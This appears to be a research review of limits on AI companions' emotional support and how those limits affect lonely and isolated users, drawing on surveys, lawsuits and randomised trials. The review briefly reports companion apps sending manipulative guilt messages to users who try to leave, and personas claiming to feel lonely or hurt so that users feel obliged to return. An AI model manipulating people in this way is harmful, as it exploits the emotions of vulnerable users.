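# Limits on emotional support from AI companions and their effects on isolated users

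## AI companions and the ways their emotional responses are limited

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, intimacy or emotional support. Most run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent conversation, and many have a name, a personality and a memory of earlier chats. Developers now restrict how companions respond emotionally, how long people may use them and what relationships they may simulate, and some lawmakers require such limits. The limits are usually meant to prevent emotional dependence and, in the most serious cases, self-harm. It is much less clear whether they help or harm people who are lonely, isolated or in distress, who may benefit most from a warm chatbot but also be most at risk.

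### Apps built for companionship, and assistants used for it

Some AI products are made for companionship. Replika, launched in 2017, gives each user a single lasting character who can be a friend or a romantic partner. Character.AI offers a large library of characters, many written by other users. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are sold for work and study, but people confide in them too.

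*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), the report of a workshop that Stanford University organised with the AI developer Anthropic, also describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". On this view, a limit that covers only specialised companion apps will miss many of the people it is meant for.

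How close users feel to an AI still seems to depend partly on the product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. Part of that gap may come from who signs up, since people who download Replika are already looking for a relationship. A survey of existing users cannot separate that wish from the app's effect.

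### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is the distress people feel when their relationships fall short of what they want. People are socially isolated when they have few social contacts, whether or not they mind. A student can be lonely in a crowded hall of residence, and a man who sees two people a month can be content.

Researchers measure loneliness and social isolation with different questionnaires. For loneliness, they usually use the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which includes items such as "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" In the standard 20-item version, people answer each item from 1 (never) to 4 (always), and positively worded items are scored in reverse. Totals run from 20 to 80, with higher scores indicating greater loneliness. For isolation, many researchers use the Lubben Social Network Scale, which was designed for older adults. Its six-item form covers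 how many relatives and friends a person hears from at least monthly, can confide in and can call on for help. Each answer scores from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more people), and a total below 12 out of 30 indicates a risk of isolation.

A chatbot doesn't count as a relative or friend on the Lubben scale, so hours of comforting conversation with one can lower a user's loneliness score without changing their isolation score. A limit that pushes people towards human company might widen their network over months but make them lonelier in the meantime. A study that reports only one of these scores can therefore miss part of a limit's effect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured loneliness and contact with real people separately in a four-week experiment with 981 people.

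### Dependence, attachment and addiction

Emotional dependence on a companion means relying on it for comfort in a way that is hard to give up and may displace other support. The term is not a diagnosis here, and *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when companions change or disappear, notes that the evidence does not establish such dependence as a clinical disorder. Heavy use alone does not amount to dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can go with casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance, or the companion playing a central role in managing the user's emotions.

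Psychologists disagree about two stronger words. The first, "attachment", has a technical meaning that goes back to John Bowlby's work on infants and their carers. An attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to in distress (a "safe haven") and draws on for the confidence to go out and do things (a "secure base"). Losing contact with that figure causes sadness or anxiety, known as separation distress.

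De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four signs of attachment. In one set of interviews, 14 Replika users described talking to the app daily, some keeping it open while they worked. People turn to companions for relief when they feel low, and in experiments loneliness does fall for a while. Replika users who were asked to imagine losing their companion expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and thought they would mourn only a pet more. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a secure base is thinner. It includes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university.

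Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues were more sceptical in a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. According to Dolan's *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (2026), they checked 12 original studies of robots and chatbots against strict psychological definitions. They found personally meaningful bonds, but no demonstration of true attachment or of a distinct behavioural addiction. One weakness of the review is that the records of the original literature search had not survived, so the team rebuilt its set of studies and does not present it as complete. Another is that two of the 12 studies had not passed peer review.

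The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because hardly anyone denies that users feel something strong. They differ over the standard of proof. De Freitas draws the four signs largely from separate studies of different people, so it is unclear whether the same users show all of them. Readers who require evidence that they do will side with Impram and Szabo for now.

"Addiction" is the other contested word. Researchers who use it strictly require lost control over the habit, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite real harm, but many use it more loosely. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Some treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, others contrasted them, and one was presented as a study of reliance but dealt with emotional bonds. More than half the samples consisted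 of college or university students, and most studies surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people seek out chatbots. The evidence in the wider literature is not much stronger. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) graded 22 empirical studies by the strength of their evidence and put 16 in the lower category and six in the moderate one.

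Loose measures of dependence make it hard to judge how limits on AI companions affect users. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence, but this figure means little unless we know what the questionnaire counted. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China using six indicators of dependence. Some describe problems, such as impaired control and the displacement of offline communication, but others, such as feeling understood by the companion, could equally describe a user whom it serves well. If a score of this kind drops after a developer imposes a limit, users may have regained control or just lost something that comforted them.

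The choice of word also affects how a bad reaction to a limit is interpreted. In 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users responded with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens these reactions to withdrawal, but adds that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. De Freitas interprets them as separation distress. If users were going through withdrawal, the pain might be part of overcoming a dependence, but if they were grieving, the company harmed them by making the change. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, suggests distinguishing harmful bonds from ordinary ones by looking for people who repeatedly cannot adapt when one particular AI relationship changes, and whose daily life suffers as a result. This proposal still needs testing, and its author accepts that a meaningful bond can support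 a person's life.

### The kinds of limit

Seven kinds of limit recur. They differ a good deal in how much they take away.

| Limit | What the developer changes | What the user might read |
|---|---|---|
| Less warmth | Fewer endearments and less simulated feeling | "That sounds like a hard day. What would help now?" |
| No romance | The companion declines romantic or sexual role-play | "I can't be your girlfriend, but I'd like to hear how it went." |
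| Reminder that it is not human | A notice at the start or at intervals | "You are talking to an AI, not a person." |
| Time limit | A suggested break or a forced stop | "You've been chatting for two hours. This chat will reopen tomorrow." |
| No guilt at goodbye | The companion lets the user go without protest | "Good night. Enjoy tomorrow with your sister." |
| Crisis referral | Signs of suicidal thinking trigger a recommendation to seek help | "Please contact a crisis line now. Here is the number." |
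| Removal of a persona or model | The developer withdraws or replaces the companion | "This character is no longer available." |

The first limit applies to what researchers call relationship-seeking, which is chatbot behaviour that invites a bond, such as simulating emotion, disclosing things about itself and appearing personally invested in the user. A companion that does less of this can still be polite and attentive. The ban on using guilt is much narrower and responds to a documented practice. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotionally manipulative messages when people tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?"

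A referral is a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation. An AI companion can make one while continuing to offer support or instead of offering it, and the two may feel very different to someone with nobody else to talk to.

Developers can limit a companion by training the model on examples of the replies they want, giving it standing written instructions, or running a second program that scans messages for signs of danger. They can also use a timer, which requires no change to the model. Training is the least precise of these methods because it can change a companion's tone in conversations the developer didn't mean to affect. Users may then experience identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual, even though its name and picture are unchanged.

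### The deaths and lawsuits behind the limits

Two deaths were a major reason these limits spread. One was that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversation with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that Character.AI had designed its product to draw children into emotional and sexualised relationships, and that it lacked adequate safeguards for a boy who expressed suicidal thoughts. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so the claim that the chatbot caused his death never went to trial.

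Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot fostered his dependence on it, validated his suicidal thinking and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him many times to seek help.

More lawsuits followed. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, and California and New York adopted laws on companion chatbots. The Raine case extended the debate from specialised apps to general assistants. Both cases concern teenagers in acute danger, but many of the resulting limits also affect adults who are merely lonely. Even if every allegation were true, it would not follow that a less warm chatbot is better for these adults.

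### Two comparisons

Knox and colleagues judge the harm a companion does by comparing it with both a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. Limits on a companion's emotional responses should be judged the same way, but the comparison should also count the benefits they withhold. Knox and colleagues do not count a failure to benefit someone as harm, yet comfort may be the main thing a lonely person loses because of a limit.

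How much a limit hurts a user depends first on when it arrives. A woman who opens a new app and finds a courteous, reserved chatbot may miss out on some comfort, but she loses nothing she had. If she has talked to an affectionate companion every night for two years and an update makes it equally reserved, she has lost someone, or what felt like someone, even though the replies on her screen may be the same as the new app's. Researchers study the first situation with randomised trials, assigning people to warm or reserved systems by chance so that they can attribute later differences to the system. For the second, they rely heavily on what users write before and after a real update, and the people who post may be those it upset most. Evidence from one situation does not settle the other. A trial in which reserved chatbots produced less dependence among newcomers would not show that making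 an existing companion more reserved frees the people already attached to it, and their grief would not show that newcomers need a warm one.

Results also depend on which users are measured. Studies in this field often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread that allows comparison across questionnaires; 0.1 SD is small and 0.5 SD is moderate. Suppose a limit improves well-being by 0.1 SD for the four in five users who have other people around them, and worsens it by 0.4 SD for the one in five who do not. The average effect is zero, so a study that reported only the average would make the limit appear harmless.

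The isolated fifth might also do better than everyone else. According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026), companions can reduce loneliness, especially for people who are isolated or homebound, but early evidence suggests that using them as a substitute may make it harder to return to human relationships. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have to measure isolation before the limit begins and recruit enough isolated people to analyse them separately. Samples made up mostly of students are poorly suited to this.

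## How lonely and distressed people use AI companions

People who seek emotional support from AI mostly use general-purpose assistants, and few of them are looking for a companion. A limit on emotional responses therefore affects people with plenty of friends as well as people who tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else.

### How many people seek emotional support from AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults whose make-up matched the census. They found that 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of the 33%, 68% used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and 5% used products designed for companionship. The survey may overstate how common this use is, because everyone in the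 sample had also agreed to talk to a chatbot for a month as part of an experiment.

US estimates of emotional AI use vary widely. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. About half of adults don't use chatbots, so the 10% is roughly one in five chatbot users. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI, and a third of those consider it a friend.

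Much of the gap probably comes from wording. Elon University describes people who confide in a chatbot, ask it about important life decisions or rehearse romantic situations with it. Pew's respondents had to see their own use as "emotional support" or "companionship". Someone who asks ChatGPT how to make peace with her brother might therefore count in Elon's survey but not in Pew's.

Use also varies widely by age. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. For companionship, the shares are 7% and 1%. Few older people who live alone have an AI companion yet, although advocates of the technology often cite them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US survey figures showing that 12% of teenagers use chatbots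 for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

Developers' figures look smaller because they usually count conversations or messages instead of people. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional exchanges such as counselling, coaching or companionship. OpenAI reported that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages that year were about relationships and personal reflection. A programmer who asks for code all day and confides in the chatbot once at night adds very little to these percentages.

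In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that the same share sent messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so each group included more than a million people, though the two may overlap.

These headline figures do not separate lonely or isolated people from everyone else. Surveys of existing companion users come closer to doing that.

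### What Stanford researchers found on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. All of them had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. Some also donated their chat histories. The preprint puts their number at 237, while the university's own account, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), puts it at 244.

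Participants had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, and 11.8% chose companionship. When they described their most-used chatbot in their own words, 51.0% described a friend, companion or romantic partner, including almost half of those who had chosen another main reason. Requests for emotional or social support appeared in 80.3% of the donated sessions, and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. The transcripts may overstate companionship, because participants chose which chats to share and a love scene in a fantasy story may not express anyone's real feelings. Even so, a rule that covered only people who give companionship as their main reason would miss most of those who describe their chatbot as a friend, companion or partner.

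Zhang and colleagues also asked how many relatives and friends each person could talk to about private matters. People with fewer such contacts were more likely to say they used chatbots mainly for companionship and were more willing to tell them personal things. Both links were weak, but they are consistent with some people turning to chatbots because they have few others to talk to.

People who used AI companions mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The result held, with smaller differences, when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from users' descriptions or from their transcripts.

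Among people who came to Character.AI for entertainment, curiosity or productivity, reported well-being was 0.30 higher for each standard deviation of intensity of use. For people who came for companionship, that slope was 0.31 lower, or roughly zero, so heavy users reported about the same well-being as light users. The gap between the two groups widened with heavier use because heavy users who came for other reasons reported higher well-being. This pattern appeared with only one of the three measures of companionship.

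Willingness to confide was more clearly linked to low well-being. Among people who came for companionship, those who disclosed more scored lower. What they disclosed may explain much of this. Of the conversations with the most personal disclosure, 60.8% dealt with emotional distress and 18.0% with suicidal thoughts. People in that state would probably score low whoever they confided in.

Published accounts of the study differ on isolated users. Stanford HAI reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks, most strongly when they wanted companionship. In the paper's main regression on intensity and network size, however, each standard deviation of intensity is associated with 0.25 more well-being for a person with an average network, and this figure falls by 0.11 for each standard deviation increase in network size. The figure would therefore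 be 0.36 for someone whose network is one standard deviation below average and 0.14 for someone whose network is one above. By these estimates, among people with few confidants, heavy users were better off than light users.

That regression combines all purposes, so it does not show that isolated people gain from companionship in particular. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly and found no evidence that the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger or weaker for people with small networks (estimate 0.07, interval −0.14 to 0.28). Only about 130 people had named companionship as their main motive, so the survey could have missed a modest difference. The result gives no good reason to think that a companion is worse for an isolated user than for a sociable one, or that it makes up for missing friends.

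### Why the survey cannot show which came first

Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran the study, told Stanford HAI that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That may be true, but a survey taken once cannot establish that the chats cause the loneliness. Suppose a man loses his wife, stops sleeping and begins talking to a Character.AI persona at night. He would appear in the data as a companionship user with low well-being whether those chats were the best part of his day or kept him away from his friends and made him miserable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot tell these cases apart.

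The well-being measure makes the problem worse because three of its six items concern loneliness, social support and belonging, so lonely people score low almost by definition. If lonely people are also the ones who seek out AI companions, companion use will correlate with low well-being scores whatever effect the companions have.

In *Living with AI Companions*, the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. After accounting for how people felt at the start, the researchers found no significant direct link between earlier use and later well-being, but they did find small indirect links of −0.02 to −0.03. People who used the chatbots heavily at the start tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the follow-up reported slightly lower well-being.

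They attribute much of this to displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Those who engaged more with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others felt worse. But the team measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so the results don't establish which came first. A person who had withdrawn from friends during a depression might use a chatbot more as a result. Another limitation is that 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the platform that recruited them.

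One study suggests that emotional isolation and chatbot use may each increase the other. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes how the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries four times over a year. At each survey, 26% to 30% had recently used chatbots for social purposes, including asking for advice on life decisions. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and increased use preceded greater isolation at the next survey.

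When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, they found only the first of these links. People who felt less connected used chatbots more, but greater use did not precede a further loss of connection. They describe the analysis as exploratory. Worsening health or a gradual falling-out with friends could also drive both loneliness and chatbot use, and they could not rule out every such cause. Experiments on loneliness provide stronger evidence on this question because random assignment can rule out these causes.

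### Earlier evidence from Replika users

Two older studies of Replika, one documenting comfort and the other harm, still influence the debate. Both describe the app before the current generation of language models, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens now.

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. About nine in ten scored as lonely on the questionnaire. Thirty students (3%) said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

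The study had no comparison group, so nobody can say what those thirty students would have done without the app. Students who were upset or bored by the app had probably stopped using it before the survey. The count may also well be too low, because it includes only students who volunteered that the app had helped them in this way. The 3% is not a rate of suicide prevention, but anyone who wants to end these conversations has to consider that thirty people believed the conversations had helped.

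In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts written between 2017 and 2021 on a Reddit forum for Replika users. They described a form of emotional dependence in which users felt that Replika had its own needs and feelings, which they had to attend to. Some kept returning to a companion that distressed them because leaving it felt cruel.

The team selected posts about mental health, and people who write on such forums tend to be unusually involved with the app, so the posts can illustrate a harm but cannot show how common it is. They do suggest that the trouble starts when a companion claims to be lonely or hurt. If so, a developer could remove those claims and keep the listening and encouragement.

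### Rehearsal, night-time relief and the only confidant

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. How much they used the chatbots did not directly predict how lonely they were. Personality, social network size and problematic use mattered more, and the full model accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness. Only 12% had started using the chatbots for companionship, while 31% had started out of curiosity about the technology.

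Liu and colleagues then used a clustering method, which groups people with similar answers, and arrived at seven kinds of user. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, list them in a review of earlier typologies:

| Level of use or involvement | Profiles |
|---|---|
| Light | Disengaged Light, AI-Wary Light, Lonely Light |
| Moderate | Well-Adjusted Moderate, Lonely Moderate |
| Frequent or dependent | Socially Challenged Frequent, Fulfilled Dependent |

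Lonely people appear among both the light and the moderate users, so a cap on hours would miss some of them. The "Fulfilled Dependent" label suggests that users can be both dependent and satisfied, which makes it hard to decide whether they need protection. These profiles are too rough for screening individuals. Clustering software produces groups from almost any data, Liu and colleagues chose seven groups partly because the result was easy to interpret, and with 404 people, the groups average fewer than 60 each.

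Some people use a companion to practise for human contact. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 7% of users had started using one to improve their social skills. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found the same use in 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Users described rehearsing relationships, exploring their identity and seeking comfort. A ban on romantic role-play would prevent a shy adult from using a companion to practise asking someone out.

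Other users want relief at a particular moment. Namvarpour and colleagues open with an illustration, not drawn from their data, of a teenager who turns to a chatbot at 2 a.m. with something that feels impossible to tell another person. Few friends can match that availability. One person surveyed by Liu and colleagues liked to chat when lonely and wanting to be left alone, because it felt safe and free of judgement. Telling such a person to talk to a friend at 2 a.m. is poor advice. A forced break that may be harmless at noon removes the only company available at that hour.

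The hardest cases are people with nobody else to tell. In the Character.AI transcripts, Zhang and colleagues found a user who remembered foster parents calling them "bad" and anxiously asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". A cold answer could repeat the rejection the user had just described, but a chatbot that agrees to the role can't do what a parent does, such as collect someone from school or notice that they have stopped eating.

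Companion use can also become a problem without being extreme. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only storytelling. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, which the researchers define as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in fewer than one in ten of the users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

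Most conversations with a possible warning sign contained no visible harm. The signs can still be useful, because some recurring combinations often appeared alongside harm, and a transcript cannot show that someone has stopped seeing friends or lost sleep. But a developer who stepped in at the first sign would interrupt many people in no evident trouble. Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated responses to patterns that recur and build up. Many of the donated histories were too short to show this, so the advice still needs testing on longer records.

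In the accounts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, users described the same comforts, but they also described companions replacing friends, disrupting schoolwork and leaving them feeling guilty or bereaved. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent these problems. The team searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the posts cannot be used to estimate how many teenagers have such problems.

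### Who stands to lose most from a limit

People with few confidants have the most to gain from a good AI companion and perhaps the most to lose from a bad one. Someone with ten close friends who spends an extra hour a week with a chatbot will probably still see most of them. Someone with one friend may drop the only regular visit they have, and may then have nobody to call if the chatbot starts responding coldly.

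This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found that the link between companionship and well-being did not clearly differ by network size, and their follow-up leaves open why companionship supplements human contact for some people and replaces it for others. Liu and colleagues conclude that some users gain social confidence while others risk deeper isolation, and that using the same approach for everyone may be ethically problematic. The research behind Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* also found that effects depend heavily on context.

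Sahandi and Banks studied 467 adults who talked to AI for social reasons, three-quarters of them with a general assistant, and sorted them into five profiles, from treating the AI as a tool to feeling intimately bonded with it. People with closer bonds reported a much stronger sense of care, closeness and belonging in the relationship, but the profiles differed only slightly in loneliness. A developer who weakened these bonds might therefore see little change in loneliness scores and conclude that users had lost nothing, when they had lost a feeling of being cared for.

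Many users would also experience a new limit as a change in a companion they already knew. People in that sample had used their companion for an average of 19 months, and half of the first Character.AI sample had used the platform for more than a year.

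## Whether an AI companion relieves loneliness

If a warm chatbot relieves loneliness no better than a word game, making it more reserved takes little away from users. Surveys of existing users cannot settle whether companions relieve loneliness, so researchers have run experiments lasting from 15 minutes to six weeks. People usually feel less lonely right after a chat, but the evidence that they are still less lonely weeks later is much weaker, and some findings suggest the opposite.

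### From fifteen minutes to a week

The strongest evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from experiments by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one, they paid online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion called Jessie, chatting with another person, watching YouTube, or sitting alone without a device. Before and after, participants answered three questions about how lonely they felt at that moment, on a 100-point scale.

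Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who talked to the chatbot Jessie (0.25 SD) and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a stranger (0.24 SD). Watching YouTube made no clear difference, and people who sat alone became lonelier. The Jessie group knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the relief did not depend on deception. But with 54 people in that group and 46 in the human group, the study had far too few participants to show that a chatbot works as well as a person. The team also excluded about half of the 601 people it recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, though the results held when it included them.

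People had also underestimated how much the chat would help. Those who have never used a companion may therefore underestimate how much help users lose when its emotional support is limited.

In the next experiment, which lasted a week, Jessie now ran on a newer model, GPT-4, and had access to earlier conversations. De Freitas and colleagues compared 314 people who completed seven daily chats with 362 who only reported their loneliness each day. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it (0.20 SD), and it fell on all seven days.

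The relief does not seem to have carried over to the next day. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, at least as fast among people who only filled in the questionnaire (1.4 points a day) as among those who chatted (0.9). If each chat had left a lasting benefit, the companion group should have pulled further ahead as the week went on. De Freitas accepts this in his later review, where he calls the relief acute and says it does not accumulate across sessions.

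### A caring chatbot against a plain assistant

Another of these experiments bears directly on limits because it varied how the chatbot behaved. De Freitas and colleagues assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots for 15 minutes. All three ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their instructions and presentation. The first, called Jessie, was caring and friendly. The second was a general assistant that would discuss any topic but gave formal, concise answers with no emotional response. The third did arithmetic, converted units, corrected grammar and declined all other requests.

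| Chatbot | Change in loneliness (100-point scale) | How far people felt heard (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | −8.7 | 70.6 |
| Plain assistant | −2.1 | 24.9 |
| Arithmetic and grammar only | +0.5 (not significant) | 11.5 |

The plain assistant gave people about a quarter of the relief that the caring one did, and the difference between them was 0.38 SD.

"Feeling heard" means believing that someone has understood your thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. Participants rated statements about this, such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and also rated the chatbot's performance, such as whether it kept track of the conversation. The team then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the companion's advantage came through each of these. For feeling heard, this meant multiplying how much the caring chatbot raised the feeling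 by how much more relief people reported when they felt more heard. By this estimate, feeling heard explained more than twice as much of the advantage as performance did.

The estimate is less secure than the main result. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, but they could not assign the feeling of being heard, and people rated that feeling at the same time as their loneliness. Someone whose mood had improved for another reason may have given Jessie a generous score.

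A moderate limit would probably reduce a companion's benefit by less than the experiment suggests. The plain assistant had no personal name, showed "Processing your request, please wait" while it composed a reply, labelled every message as AI-generated and kept to the task. A developer who stops a companion from professing love but lets it keep asking about the user's day removes much less than that. If most of the benefit comes from feeling heard, a companion could lose its simulated feelings and still provide most of that benefit, as long as it responds attentively. The participants were also newcomers on their first chat, so the 0.38 SD figure does not measure the effect on people whose existing companion becomes less warm.

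Asking people how lonely they are just before a chat might prompt them to report an improvement afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran a version with 713 people in which they asked only at the end. People who had talked to Jessie scored 25.6 for loneliness, and those who had talked to the arithmetic and grammar chatbot scored 36.9. This difference of 0.40 SD suggests that the momentary relief is real.

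### Two weeks with a supportive chatbot

The psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues found no such benefit when they measured loneliness after two weeks of daily chats (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*). They assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate their feelings and check in on them. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

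Students who texted a peer became less lonely than those who wrote in a journal, but students who talked to a chatbot did not. Loneliness fell by about 9% in the peer group, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2% in the chatbot group, which The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports was the same as for journaling.

Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The researchers also stress that they found no sign of the chatbot making anyone lonelier. Students could keep using their chat room for a week after the trial, and those with a human partner were more than twice as likely to do so as those with Sam, according to Metko's summary of the study for the newsletter BrainPost.

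Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. Li suggests that people also need to give support, and that a chatbot never lets them. The trial did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, designers face a problem, because a chatbot can imitate the chance to give support only by pretending to need something, which made some Replika users feel guilty about leaving.

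De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Either could have favoured the human partner. The objection is weaker for the comparison with journaling, where neither group had met anyone. A better reason for caution there is that the trial, with roughly a hundred students in each group, could easily have missed a benefit of 0.2 SD.

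The comparison with journaling is also more useful for judging a limit on emotional support, because a developer who restricts Sam does not give each user a friendly first-year student to talk to instead.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services.

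Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. Those participants also saw people in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt they had more social support (0.10 SD). Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD, perhaps because the two-week group was still using AI less, by their own account. Their general well-being and emotional state did not clearly change.

Few of these people were using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants described asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues instead of asking the chatbot. The likely explanation is that small practical questions give people a reason to talk to each other, and they lose that reason when they can ask AI.

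A rule that makes ChatGPT less affectionate would not stop people from asking it for a recipe instead of calling their mother. The gain came from using AI less, so there is no reason to expect it from a less affectionate AI that people use just as much.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who depend on a companion, because Zhao and colleagues admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably screened out those who would miss it most. More people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group (26% against 14%), though the result remained when the team adjusted for this. The benefit also seems to depend on having somebody to turn to. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers mentioned improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a worse or mixed experience. A person with no relatives or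 colleagues to ask might well have a worse or mixed experience too.

### Three to six weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The 155 who finished completed the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale four times. The two groups did not differ significantly at any point in loneliness or in a broader measure of social health that includes belonging to a community. However, with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could have been too small to detect an effect smaller than moderate.

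The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game players after one week and again after two (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale). The difference had disappeared by the third week. The early difference might mean that chatting made people more eager to see others, or that it reminded them of what they lacked.

People's own accounts were not a reliable guide to the benefit. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day, where 1 would be a perfect match). Yet they scored no better on the social health questionnaire. Either the questionnaire was not sensitive enough to detect what they had noticed, or they had mistaken a pleasant experience for a change in their lives. User testimonials that developers cite to defend a companion have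 the same problem.

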